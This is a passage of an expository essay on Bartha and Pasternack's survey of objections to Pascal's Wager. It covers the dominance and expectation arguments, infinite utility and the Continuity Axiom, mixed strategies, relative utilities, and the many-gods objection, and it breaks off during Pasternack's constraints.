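# Bartha and Pasternack's survey of objections to Pascal's Wager

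## The Wager's versions and the dominance argument

Pascal's Wager is an argument for seeking belief in God on the ground that belief is the better bet. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician and religious writer who did early work on probability, left it among the notes for a book he never finished. The notes came out in 1670 as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). The fragment containing the Wager, which Pascal headed "Infinite—nothing", fills three or four printed pages. The philosopher Ian Hacking described the manuscript as two sheets with writing in every direction, full of corrections and afterthoughts. Readers have had to decide where one argument stops and the next begins.

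Unlike Anselm and Aquinas, Pascal does not try to prove that God exists. "Reason can decide nothing here," he writes, and he asks instead which way of living is the better gamble for someone who cannot find out. The answer gives a practical reason to seek belief but does not change the evidence for God's existence. In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Paul Bartha compares the Wager to a lottery ticket, which can be worth buying at a low chance of winning if the prize is big enough. The size of the prize is a reason to buy the ticket, but not to think it will win. Likewise, to "wager for God" is to hear masses, take holy water and live as believers do, in the hope that belief will follow.

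Others had reasoned similarly before Pascal. In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, Franklin traces such reasoning back to the Christian apologist Arnobius, around 300 CE, and finds close parallels in books by the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond (1637) and the English theologian William Chillingworth (1638). In *The Buddha's Lucky Throw and Pascal's Wager*, Finnigan finds a wager about karma and rebirth in the Apaṇṇaka Sutta, a record of teachings from about 400 BCE. Pascal added an explicit account of how chances and payoffs combine, which is why Hacking called the Wager the first well-understood contribution to decision theory, the study of rational choice.

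Bartha and Lawrence Pasternack edited the collection *Pascal's Wager* (Cambridge University Press, 2018), with parts on the argument's history, its assessment and its extensions in current decision theory. Their 24-page *Introduction* (Bartha and Pasternack 2018) opens with a sketch of the Wager and the reasons it still matters. They then explain standard decision theory, which deals only in finite values, and a simple extension to infinite ones, which they regard as a plausible approximation to Pascal's own views. After that, they give the main passages of the *Pensées* in translation, with a decision-theoretic analysis, and briefly review the objections before summarising the chapters.

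Bartha and Pasternack's *Pascal's Wager* lists six objections on pages 14 and 15. Page 14 covers the many-gods objection (the Wager supports rival gods who offer infinite rewards just as well as Pascal's), doubts about whether infinite utility makes sense, and the complaint that faith taken up for the reward is inauthentic. Page 15 covers evidentialism, the view that belief should follow only the evidence; the mixed-strategies objection, that letting a coin decide whether to wager looks just as good as wagering; and the objection that nothing justifies a positive probability for God's existence. This last objection bears on even the simplest version of the Wager.

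### A one-dollar bet

A decision table is a grid with acts as rows, possible states of the world as columns, and the value of each outcome in the cells. The values are utilities, numbers for how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, by Alan Hájek, has a convenient example. A game costs $1 to play. If a fair coin lands heads, the player receives $3; if it lands tails, nothing. Suppose each dollar is worth as much to the player as any other, so that dollars can stand in for utilities. After subtracting the price of the game, the table is:

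| | Heads (credence 1/2) | Tails (credence 1/2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Do not play | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A credence is the agent's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. An act's expected utility is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For playing, this is (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1) = 1/2. Standard decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility, so the player should play. With a prize of $2, playing and not playing both have an expected utility of 0, so either choice is rational.

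If the organiser instead refunds the dollar on tails, playing brings 2 on heads and 0 on tails, while declining brings 0 either way. Playing then dominates declining, because it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The player can see this without estimating how often the coin lands heads.

### Three arguments in one fragment

In 1972, Hacking found three arguments in the fragment, and most later writers start from that division. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, counts at least three. Bartha and Pasternack list arguments from dominance, expectation and dominating expectation, and add one from strict dominance, where an act does better in every state.

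The dominance argument rests on one sentence: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." Hájek, following the decision theorist Edward McClennen, sets it out like this:

| | God exists | There is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | Total gain | Status quo |
| Wagering against God | Misery | Status quo |

This has the same structure as the game with the refund, but it is slightly stronger because the worst result of wagering for God is as good as the best result of wagering against, a relation McClennen named superdominance. Ordinary dominance reasoning can fail when the choice affects which outcome occurs. A student might reason that, pass or fail, the term is more pleasant without studying, but studying affects whether the student passes. With superdominance, wagering for God is at least as good as wagering against even if the choice has such an influence.

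Pascal moves to the expectation argument when his imagined opponent worries about the stake. He supposes "an equal risk of gain and of loss", which modern readers take as a credence of 1/2 in God, and he measures the prize in lives. The gambler stakes one life. If the prize were two lives, Pascal says, one "might still wager"; if it were three, it would be imprudent to refuse. In fact the prize is an eternity of happy life. The table compares the three prizes with the choice of keeping one's single life, and leaves out any punishment for wagering against God, which would only help Pascal:

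| | God exists (credence 1/2) | God does not exist (credence 1/2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God, prize of two lives | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wager for God, prize of three lives | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wager for God, prize of eternal happiness | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
| Wager against God | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pascal's verdicts on wagering one life to win two or three follow from the arithmetic, but they assume a credence of one half in God's existence, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". Not knowing which of two possibilities is true does not make them equally likely. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but that does not make its chance of winning one half. Thomas Morris has defended the figure for an agent whose evidence for and against God is balanced, but the argument does not apply to the many readers of Pascal whose evidence favoured one side.

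It turns out that Pascal can do without the half. All he needs, he says, is "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". This is the argument from dominating expectation, or the Canonical Wager, the version with an infinite reward and any positive, non-infinitesimal credence in God. (An infinitesimal is a number above zero but smaller than every positive real number.) Hájek's reconstruction has three premises, which Bartha also adopted in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007):

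1. Either God exists or not, and a person can wager for God or against. Salvation has infinite utility, and the other three outcomes have finite utilities f1, f2 and f3.
2. Rationality requires a positive, non-infinitesimal credence p in God's existence.
3. Rationality requires the act with the greatest expected utility, when there is one.

| | God exists (credence p) | God does not exist (credence 1 − p) |
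|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

The calculation uses two rules: infinity plus any finite number is infinity, and infinity times any positive real number is infinity. So

EU(wager for God) = (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f1) = ∞

EU(wager against God) = (p × f2) + ((1 − p) × f3) = a finite number.

Wagering for God has the higher expected utility whether p is a half or one in a million, and however much a religious life requires a person to give up. If f1 is −1,000 and f3 is +1,000, the expected utility of wagering for God is still infinite. Some commentators replace f2 with negative infinity to represent damnation, which would make wagering against God even worse. Hájek thinks a finite value fits the text better, since Pascal writes that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect.

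### What the believer stands to lose

Hacking held that all three arguments were valid, meaning that their conclusions follow from their premises. Hájek (2018), in *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager*, denies that any of them is valid. His objection to the Canonical Wager relies on infinity and mixed strategies. The dominance argument involves neither. If it worked, it would be the most useful of the three, because Pascal would not need to assume an infinite reward or put a number on anyone's credence.

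The dominance argument depends on the right-hand column of the table, where "status quo" appears twice. Pascal's imagined opponent objects to this, saying "I may perhaps wager too much." If God does not exist, someone who spent decades on masses and self-denial did so for nothing. Pascal more or less concedes the point. He goes on to speak of a stake, saying only that it is finite, and near the end of the fragment he names some of what the convert gives up: "poisonous pleasures, glory and luxury". A convert may be glad to be rid of these, but Franklin describes the intended reader as a worldly Parisian of about 1660, who presumably enjoys them.

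In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, Paul Saka assumes that religion is a comfort, so he gives the believer 250 units of happiness in a godless world and the unbeliever 200. This goes further than Pascal, who says at this stage only that the believer loses nothing. Saka then considers a happy hedonist and a miserable puritan. Swapping the two figures makes wagering for God the worse choice if God does not exist, so it no longer dominates.

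Hájek identifies a second loss. Pascal lists "the true" among the things a person can lose and error among the things to shun. If God does not exist, only the believer is in error, so the two outcomes differ even for a puritan who enjoys a religious life. Pascal answers that neither choice is more unreasonable than the other, since everyone has to choose. That may excuse the believer for risking error, but the error, if it is one, is still a loss.

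If Pascal replied that the loss is trivial beside the prize, he would be giving up the dominance argument. Dominance compares outcomes within each state, so an advantage in one state, however large, cannot make up for a small disadvantage in another. Weighing a large gain against a small loss requires asking how likely each is, which means calculating expected utility. Pascal seems to have seen this, because he turns to expected utility next.

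### Credence zero

Even if the believer loses nothing, the argument fails for anyone who is certain that God does not exist. Suppose the player in the coin game with the refund learns that the coin has tails on both sides. Playing and declining then both bring 0, and the prize for heads is irrelevant. Similarly, as Finnigan explains, a credence of zero removes the "God exists" column from the table, leaving the status quo in both rows. The strict atheist may wager for God without losing anything, but has no reason to.

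The Canonical Wager also fails when the credence in God's existence is zero. On the usual convention that infinity times zero is zero, the two expected utilities reduce to f1 and f3, and no premise makes f1 greater than f3. But in that version Pascal at least includes an explicit premise that the credence is positive, which an atheist can be asked to accept or reject. He has not yet introduced such a premise in the dominance argument.

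In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson find a credence of zero in God's existence dogmatic on the face of it, since the evidence against God could hardly be that decisive. An atheist who thinks the idea of an all-powerful and perfectly good being is contradictory will disagree. Hájek and Jackson also distinguish zero credence from certainty that God does not exist. The probability that a radium atom decays at exactly noon is zero, because the probability is spread over a continuum of instants, yet the atom may decay then. Similarly, someone might think God's existence is possible and still give it probability zero. Hájek and Jackson think a dominance argument should persuade such a person to wager, even though expected utility does not. This seems right if wagering is free, because the expected utilities tie and wagering does better if God exists, which this person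 considers possible. The argument gives an atheist who thinks God is impossible no reason to wager.

McClennen's reading offers another possible defense of the dominance argument. If reason can decide nothing, perhaps the agent should have no credence in God, not even zero, and should choose by the outcomes alone. The dominance argument then appears to be valid. But this reading conflicts with the Canonical Wager, which requires a positive credence. Pascal could address the two arguments to different people, but he presents them to one opponent in one conversation. Hájek (2012), in *Blaise and Bayes*, also argues that the dominance argument remains invalid even after he strengthens McClennen's version in two ways that fit Pascal's text.

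### Gain in this life

At the end of the fragment Pascal returns to the cost of wagering and denies that there is any. The convert will be faithful, honest, humble, grateful and generous, will have other pleasures in place of the poisonous ones, and "will thereby gain in this life". That changes one cell of the table:

| | God exists | There is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | Total gain (ranked first) | A better earthly life (ranked second) |
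| Wagering against God | Misery (ranked last) | Status quo (ranked third) |

The worst result of wagering for God is now strictly better than the best result of wagering against. Hájek calls this superduperdominance and accepts the argument as valid. An atheist who gives God's existence zero credence but accepts the table would still have to wager for God, because the table assigns more value to a religious life even if God does not exist.

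The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that religion benefits the believer in this life, and the happy hedonist is as much of a problem here as before. Bartha, in The Philosophers' Magazine, takes up Saka's point that the research is mixed, with some studies finding that religious belief helps individuals and harms societies. Even a clear average benefit would not be enough, because Pascal needs a benefit for the particular person deciding. Finnigan's criticism of the Buddhist wager also applies. People who reject rebirth can behave well for other reasons, and presumably so can people who reject God. Honesty and generosity count in favour of wagering only if the agent would otherwise have less of them.

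William James and Jeff Jordan use the premise more cautiously, according to Bartha. They keep a positive credence in God and let the reward be finite but much larger than anything else in the table. If the believer is also better off in a godless world (f1 greater than f3), wagering for God is the better choice at any positive credence. The earthly benefit is still an empirical claim, and Pascal supports it with a promise that the gain will become plain "at each step you take on this road", which doesn't help a reader who is still deciding whether to wager.

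## Infinite utility and the validity of the argument

The Canonical Wager includes no claim that believers benefit in this life, because an infinite prize outweighs whatever they give up. It uses the extended real numbers, which are the ordinary number line with ∞ and −∞ added at the ends. In this system, adding a finite number to ∞ or multiplying ∞ by a positive number gives ∞.

The sum ∞ − ∞ is undefined. The addition rule matches Pascal's remark that "unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". Hájek (2003) points out in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that the rule also suits Pascal's view of salvation as the best thing possible, which nothing could improve. The multiplication rule lets the argument work at any positive credence, but it also causes most of the argument's problems.

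### The Continuity Axiom

Pascal's third premise is that rationality requires choosing the act with the greatest expected utility. The usual defense of that rule is a theorem about preferences. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives a version with five axioms. Under the first four, the agent ranks all outcomes consistently, prefers a gamble with better prizes, prefers a gamble with a better chance of the better prize, and treats a gamble on gambles according to the laws of probability. The fifth, the Continuity Axiom, is that any outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. If an agent's preferences obey all five, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem gives no reason to think the gamble with the highest expected utility is best if the preferences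 violate any of the axioms.

With ordinary prizes the Continuity Axiom is easy to satisfy. Someone who values dollars at face value ranks $1 between $10 and $0, and finds $1 exactly as good as a one-in-ten chance of $10. Now replace the $10 with salvation. A gamble that gives salvation with probability p, and otherwise $0, has this expected utility:

(p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × 0) = ∞ if p is positive, and 0 if p is zero.

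No value of p makes the gamble worth exactly $1. Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that controls the chance of salvation. As the agent turns it down, the gamble stays better than $1 until the chance reaches zero, when its value suddenly drops below $1.

McClennen concluded that Pascal's premises undercut each other. The infinite utility in the decision table violates an axiom, and without that axiom Pascal loses the standard reason for maximising expected utility. Bartha adds that two more axioms fail. One requires the agent to prefer a better chance of the same prize, but a 99 per cent chance of salvation and a 1 per cent chance both have infinite expected utility, so the agent is indifferent between them. The other requires the agent to prefer better prizes at the same chances, but a half chance of salvation with a consolation prize of $1 is no better than the same chance with no consolation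 prize.

The Continuity Axiom may be the easiest of these to give up. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Bartha compares Pascal's preferences with those of people who would not trade a river or an ecosystem for any sum of money. Such people may be wrong, but it would be odd for decision theorists to assume from the start that they are irrational. The rule about better chances is much harder to give up. Someone who wants salvation above everything else but doesn't care whether the chance of it is 99 per cent or 1 per cent seems to have misunderstood something.

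### Letting a coin decide

The same indifference is behind the mixed-strategies objection, which Antony Duff raised in 1986 and Hájek developed in 2003. A mixed strategy lets a chance device, such as a coin, decide which act to perform. Suppose that wagering against God has an expected utility of 50, and that the agent has some positive credence in God:

| Act | Chance of wagering for God | Expected utility |
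|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 | ∞ |
| Wager for God if a fair coin lands heads | 1/2 | (1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × 50) = ∞ |
| Wager for God if one ticket in a million wins | 1/1,000,000 | (1/1,000,000 × ∞) + (999,999/1,000,000 × 50) = ∞ |
| Wager against God outright | 0 | 50 |

The first three acts have the same expected utility, so an agent who accepts all of Pascal's premises can buy the lottery ticket, almost certainly lose, and still have done everything the premises require. It therefore does not follow that one must wager for God outright.

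So far the premises at least exclude the last row. Duff and Hájek argue that in practice nobody is ever in that row. A person who ignores the Wager and goes for a beer might still end up wagering for God some day, and so might someone who practises devil worship to avoid it. Any positive probability of that, multiplied by infinity, is infinity. Every act then has the same expected utility, so decision theory cannot rank them. Hájek takes this to refute using ∞ in decision theory in this way.

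One could object that Hájek has attacked a premise rather than the argument's validity, since Pascal's table has only two rows and the coin toss adds a third. Hájek answers that decision theorists normally treat mixed strategies as available whenever the pure acts are, without listing them. He also admits that the distinction may not matter much, because an argument with a false premise fails just as an invalid one does.

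The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further problem, "Pascal's Revenge", that may affect even people who reject Pascal's premises. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that Pascal described the decision correctly. One billionth of infinity is still infinity, so all of this person's acts also have infinite expected utility.

### Tossing it again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, replies that the coin toss only delays the decision. If the coin lands tails, the agent is still an unbeliever facing the Wager. If tossing was rational the first time, it is rational again, so the agent keeps tossing until the coin lands heads, which happens eventually with probability 1. An agent who foresees this might as well wager at once.

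Hájek wrote in a note that losing the toss changes nothing, because the agent's expectation remains infinite whatever happens next. Monton thinks this is a mistake, because a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $500 is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it loses. He is right about the ticket, but Hájek was talking about the agent, who may still come to wager for God by some other route after losing the toss.

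In a 2012 reply to Monton, Robertson proposed a set of growing dice. The agent rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one, and wagers for God only if a die lands on 1. The probability of never rolling a 1 is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2,

so an agent can keep accepting mixed strategies forever and still have an even chance of never wagering. Kenny Easwaran and Monton replied that the wager becomes certain again if the agent can roll at uncountably many moments, more than any endless list could number. They concede that nobody could physically do this, but think a real agent should do what the idealised one would end up doing.

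Monton's own caveats seem more damaging than the dice. An atheist could decide to remain one for fifty years and then believe, which has infinite expected utility as long as there is some chance of living that long. Monton also grants that if someone might come to believe without trying, his reply gives them no reason to try. Pascal advises unbelievers to try, and most of them presumably have some small chance of converting without trying.

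### Schlesinger's Principle

A more direct reply is that the acts are not really tied. George Schlesinger proposed that when two acts offer the same prize, the agent should prefer the one with the higher probability of winning it. Schlesinger's Principle ranks outright wagering above the coin toss, and the coin toss above the lottery. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, support the same judgment with a choice between two equally happy and equally endless heavens. One has a probability of 0.999999 and the other 0.000001, with annihilation as the alternative in both cases. Nobody would hesitate to choose the first. Jackson and Rogers conclude that the mixed-strategies objection reveals a problem with the formal apparatus, not with the substance of the Wager.

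Roy Sorensen and McClennen called Schlesinger's principle ad hoc. For finite prizes it is unnecessary, since a higher chance of the same good prize already gives a higher expected utility. For infinite prizes the expected utilities are equal, and Schlesinger breaks the tie with a principle that no theorem supports. A defender of the Wager who relies on the principle can therefore no longer appeal to expected utility alone and needs to explain how the two rules fit together, though the objection doesn't show that the principle is false.

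### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek instead proposes replacing ∞ with a value that shrinks when halved. One source of such values is the surreal numbers, John Conway's number system, which includes infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. If salvation is worth the infinite surreal number ω, the coin toss has roughly half the expected utility of wagering outright, and both are still infinitely better than anything on earth.

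But in this system ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² is infinitely greater, so salvation is no longer the best thing possible. Hájek thinks any repair will face the same dilemma. If salvation's value obeys both the addition rule and the multiplication rule, the coin toss is as good as the wager and the argument is invalid. If it obeys neither, something could be better than salvation, which Pascal would not have accepted. Pascal needs a value that nothing can increase but that a lower probability reduces, and Hájek saw no prospect of finding one.

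The second half of the dilemma is mainly a problem for Pascal's theology, since someone deciding whether to go to mass has little reason to care whether a greater heaven is conceivable. Sylvia Wenmackers points out that a larger number on the scale does not imply that a larger reward exists, and Michael Rota suggests that salvation could be the best thing for humans as they are. Jackson and Rogers would give up the claim that salvation is unsurpassable, which they find less plausible than the claim that a better chance of salvation is preferable to a worse one.

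### Earthly and heavenly value

Another of Hájek's repairs dispenses with infinite numbers altogether. Each outcome has a two-part utility, (earthly, heavenly), in which salvation has a heavenly value of 1 and everything else has 0. The agent compares heavenly values first and looks at earthly values only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/100 in God, and that a religious life is worth 10 earthly units and a worldly one 50:

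| Act | Expected earthly value | Expected heavenly value |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 10 | 0.01 |
| Toss a coin | 30 | 0.005 |
| One ticket in a million | 49.99996 | 0.00000001 |
| Wager against God outright | 50 | 0 |

Outright wagering now ranks highest, with the mixed strategies below it in the right order. The earthly column ranks the strategies in reverse, but this doesn't affect the result. Every number in the table is finite, yet the agent violates the Continuity Axiom, because no probability of heaven is exactly as good as one more earthly unit.

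Hájek objects that value need not have only two parts, earthly and heavenly. God could have created a third that outranks heavenly value as heavenly value outranks earthly value, and salvation would then be negligible by comparison.

### Bartha's relative utilities

Bartha tries to escape the dilemma by not giving salvation a value of its own. He works with relative utility, a ratio comparing the values of two outcomes, both measured from a third. For ordinary outcomes A and B, measured from a base point Z that is no better than either, the formula is

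U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

If A is $3, B is $12 and Z is $0, the ratio is 1/4, so the agent finds $3 exactly as good as a one-in-four chance of $12.

Bartha then extends the ratio to infinite cases by defining it through preferences. Salvation has infinite utility relative to $1 if the agent would give up the $1 for any chance of salvation, however small, with Z as the result of losing. Turned round, the utility of $1 relative to salvation is 0. Measuring every outcome in the Wager against salvation gives a very simple table:

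| | God exists (credence p) | God does not exist (credence 1 − p) | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 1 | 0 | p |
| Wager against God | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A coin toss between the two rows has an expected relative utility of p/2, so outright wagering is better. A higher chance of wagering for God always gives a higher expected relative utility. Bartha drops the Continuity Axiom, keeps the other four, and proves that an agent whose preferences obey them should maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome. (The rule can leave ties among lesser outcomes, but this table has no tie at the top.) Schlesinger's Principle follows from the theory, which answers the charge that it is ad hoc. The proof also answers McClennen's worry about the missing theorem.

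The table seems to make all earthly outcomes equally worthless. Bartha replies that an agent can still compare them by measuring them against one another, which recovers the ordinary ratios.

As for the dilemma, salvation's utility relative to any earthly good is ∞, and no outcome can have a relative utility of ∞ + 1. A critic can still ask why no reward could be infinitely better than salvation. Bartha answers that ratios do not place salvation at a particular point on a scale, so there is no next point for a better reward to occupy. Pascal can therefore consistently assume that salvation is unsurpassable, which Hájek had thought impossible, though Bartha's answer does not prove that it is. According to Hájek and Jackson, Hájek later used Bartha's theory as one way to make the argument valid.

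This also means that the argument persuades fewer people. If salvation has infinite relative utility for an agent, the agent already prefers any chance of it to any earthly good, so an agent with a positive credence in God is already disposed to wager. Bartha accepts this. He writes that the superiority of wagering "is the starting point", and that Pascal's task is to show that his own preferences are coherent. All decision theory starts from preferences, but usually an agent's attitudes to simple gambles can lead to a surprising verdict about a complicated one. Here the verdict follows almost immediately from the preferences. A worldly gambler who would not swap a comfortable life for a one-in-a-billion chance of heaven does not have Pascal's preferences, and decision theory does not require him to have them.

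### Credences that escape the Wager

These repairs don't change the premise about probability, so an atheist with credence zero still has no reason to wager. Pascal could appeal to regularity, the principle that a rational agent gives probability zero only to what is impossible. If God's existence is possible, regularity requires a positive credence in it. But Hájek notes that regularity would also require the agent to give some probability to ending up a wagerer by accident, which strengthens the mixed-strategies objection to the original argument.

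Regularity also conflicts with ordinary probability theory, which must assign probability zero to some possible events, such as an atom decaying at exactly noon. Some philosophers avoid this conflict by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, but an infinitesimal credence in God hardly helps Pascal more than a credence of zero. If salvation is worth ω and the agent's credence in God is 1/ω, their product is 1. With the earthly values used above, wagering for God is then worth about 1 + 10 = 11, less than the 50 for wagering against.

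Pascal excludes infinitesimal credences when he says that there is not "an infinity of chances of loss", but he doesn't show that they are irrational. Oppy (2018), in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, sees no good reason to allow infinite utilities but forbid infinitesimal credences, since the two are natural counterparts. In his preferred arithmetic their product is undefined, so maximising expected utility doesn't settle whether to wager. Wenmackers finds that the result depends on the sizes of the credence and the utility. For instance, a credence of 1/√ω is infinitesimal, but multiplied by a utility of ω it gives √ω, which is still infinite, so the agent should wager. She also asks whether human beings can have infinitesimal credences at all. Two-part utilities avoid the problem, because even an infinitesimal amount of heavenly value outranks any earthly value.

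Real people's credences are probably not this exact. Most people could give only a rough range for how likely it is that a neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Hájek argued in 2000 that the Wager fails if an agent may have an imprecise credence in God, covering a range that includes zero. An agent whose credence runs from 0 to 0.2, for example, has not ruled out zero, and at zero wagering has no advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Susanna Rinard replied in 2018 that if God's existence is contingent (neither necessary nor impossible), it is irrational to have a range that includes zero.

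Rinard's condition is demanding, because philosophers of religion commonly hold that God exists necessarily or not at all. Hájek and Jackson add that an agent could respect regularity and still start the range at an infinitesimal. The premise looks reasonable for an ordinary agnostic who thinks God might well exist, but it is much less secure as a requirement on everybody, which is what Pascal needs it to be.

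### A large enough finite prize

Infinity was supposed to make the argument work for everyone with a positive credence. Hájek points out that a finite prize can do the same for any finite audience. Take all the people who will ever live and who have a positive, non-infinitesimal credence in God, and find the lowest credence among them, p_min. A finite reward f is enough if

(f × p_min) + (f1 × (1 − p_min)) > (f2 × p_min) + (f3 × (1 − p_min)),

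where f1, f2 and f3 are, as before, the values of wagering for a God who does not exist, wagering against one who does, and wagering against one who does not. Let f1 be 10, f2 and f3 both 50, and p_min one in a million. Then any reward above 40,000,010 makes wagering the better choice for the most sceptical person in the group, and so for everyone else.

This finite Wager needs no special arithmetic. It satisfies the Continuity Axiom, and the coin toss has a lower expected utility than wagering outright because half of a finite number is smaller than the whole. Hájek notes the irony that rationality can require wagering for a God who offers a large finite reward, but not for one whose reward is infinite.

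Pascal would lose the "infinity of an infinitely happy life" that he promised, and could no longer claim that nothing would be better. The argument would also depend on the numbers again. With the reward fixed at 40,000,010, a newcomer with a credence of one in a billion values wagering at about 10.04 and should decline. Raising the reward to about 40 billion would make wagering worthwhile for this person, but Pascal would then have to explain why salvation is worth 40 billion and not 40 million. He would also have to persuade the sceptic to value it that highly, and could no longer dismiss the sacrifices of a religious life without measuring them.

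## Rival gods and belief at will

According to the many-gods objection, the Wager's decision table has too few columns because it leaves out other gods, who might reward other things. This objection applies whether the prize is infinite or merely huge. Another objection is to the row for wagering for God. If wagering for God means believing in God, nobody can do it just by choosing to.

### Diderot's imam

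"An Imam could reason just as well this way," the French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote of the Wager in the eighteenth century. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, a chapter of Bartha and Pasternack's volume, turns the remark into a table with one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims:

| | Christian-favouring god exists | Muslim-favouring god exists | No god exists | Expected utility |
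|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Choose neither | finite | finite | finite | finite |

If an agent gives both gods positive credence, the two religions tie in expected utility, even if the agent thinks one god is a thousand times likelier than the other. If each god also sends outsiders to an infinitely bad hell, the first two rows contain both ∞ and −∞, so their expected utilities are undefined.

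Even without the hells, the table still ranks atheism last. In 1983 the philosopher Michael Martin removed that advantage too, by imagining a god who punishes believers and rewards people who believe in no god. Duncan adds a column for a milder god of this kind, who saves non-believers and lets believers cease to exist. All three rows then have infinite expected utility. As with Pascal's God, the non-believer needs only a positive credence that this god exists, since believing in it would be self-defeating.

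The tie comes from the arithmetic of ∞, so the usual reply is the one Schlesinger gave to the coin toss: among equal infinite prizes, choose the likeliest. Duncan accepts that probabilities must matter. He represents salvation by an arbitrarily large finite number, H, and finds that Christianity beats non-belief when

p_c − p_s > f/H,

where p_c and p_s are the credences in the Christian-favouring god and the sceptic-favouring one, and f is the expected worldly advantage of not being a Christian. Since H can be as large as we like, f/H is practically zero, and the question is simply which god is more probable. At 0.00002 against 0.00001, Christianity wins easily.

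Jackson, in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, also relies on probability. She concludes that atheism and agnosticism are irrational, assuming that some traditional religion is more likely to be true than a theology in which atheists go to heaven and theists to hell. But this comparison adds together the probabilities of religions that the agent has to choose between. Suppose ten mutually exclusive religions each have a credence of 0.1 per cent, and a god who rewards unbelief has 0.5 per cent. Together the religions are twice as likely as that god, at 1 per cent, but each one is only a fifth as likely, so unbelief is the best bet.

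Few people would assign a probability as high as 0.5 per cent to a god who rewards unbelief. Duncan argues that a god who saves only Christians is hardly more probable, because a perfect being would not exclude people from salvation for an innocent belief. Philip Quinn had replied that nobody deserves salvation, so God wrongs nobody by withholding it. Duncan compares such a god to a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except the one with red hair, which is unfair even though none of the children deserved candy. A god who saves only non-believers is also unfair, but slightly less so, because the Wager is for people without sufficient evidence, and non-believers at least withhold belief when evidence is lacking. Since scripture supports the Christian god and morality supports the other, Duncan thinks nobody can tell which of the two tiny probabilities is larger.

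That last step is doubtful. A wagerer needs to know only which probability is larger, not by how much, and a reader who thinks the Gospels are even modest evidence may be confident about which is larger. A reader who shares Duncan's low opinion of both gods gets no recommendation from the Wager.

### Living traditions and realistic options

Other defenders try to keep the invented gods out of the table. Jordan compares them to a coin landing on its edge, a logical possibility that people reasonably ignore when they bet. He would admit only gods backed by a living tradition that generations of inquirers have examined.

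Pasternack (2012), whose paper *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* shares its main title with Duncan's, objects that this won't persuade non-believers, the people the Wager is for. They have no reason to trust a religious tradition's examination of itself. He also doubts that age makes a tradition much more credible. Aquinas may have been as able as Newton, but Newton knew the law of inertia, which undermines Aquinas's argument that motion requires a first mover. People also believed for centuries that demons spread disease. And under Jordan's rule, the first Christians should have rejected Christianity, since it had no tradition yet.

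Even if tradition counts, appealing to it doesn't answer Diderot's objection, because Islam is a living tradition. Tradition also doesn't rule out universalism, the doctrine that God saves everyone, which Pasternack traces to Origen and other early Christian writers.

Franklin's more practical filter is to consider only the options one finds realistic, as real decision-makers do. The risk committee of a nuclear power plant, he says, does not give up on precautions because philosophers can imagine endless other catastrophes. An example from James Cargile gives Franklin some mathematical support. Cargile imagined a different god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number best. Nobody can give all of these gods a positive credence, because uncountably many positive credences would add up to more than 1. So conceivability alone can't justify giving a god a positive credence,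 though this doesn't tell us which gods to leave out.

Franklin thinks the realistic options for Pascal's readers were Catholicism and atheism. Saka replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that they also knew about Judaism, Islam and several kinds of Protestantism. Franklin admits that there were two Catholic options. The Jesuits held that good works might be enough for salvation, which would give some people who wagered against God a chance at the infinite prize. For a modern reader, Franklin sketches a table with credences of 70 per cent in materialist atheism, 10 per cent in the sect of the reader's parents, 10 per cent in a vague spirituality, 1 per cent in the Hindu school of Advaita Vedanta and 0.5 per cent in Mormonism. Such a reader can still reason as Pascal did, but won't necessarily choose Catholicism.

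### Pasternack's four constraints

Pasternack proposes four constraints meant to exclude gods using only what a person already accepts by taking part in the Wager, so that an atheist would have to exclude those gods too.

The stability constraint requires that everyone who makes the same choice get the same result if the god exists. The Norse trickster Loki violates this constraint because he might reward one follower and turn away another on a whim. The agent therefore can't assign a value to following Loki if he exists, and so can't calculate the expected utility of following him.

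The outcome plurality constraint requires a god's rewards to depend on what people choose. A universalist god fails this constraint because it rewards everyone, whatever they choose. Following an exclusive god instead earns the reward whichever of the two exists.

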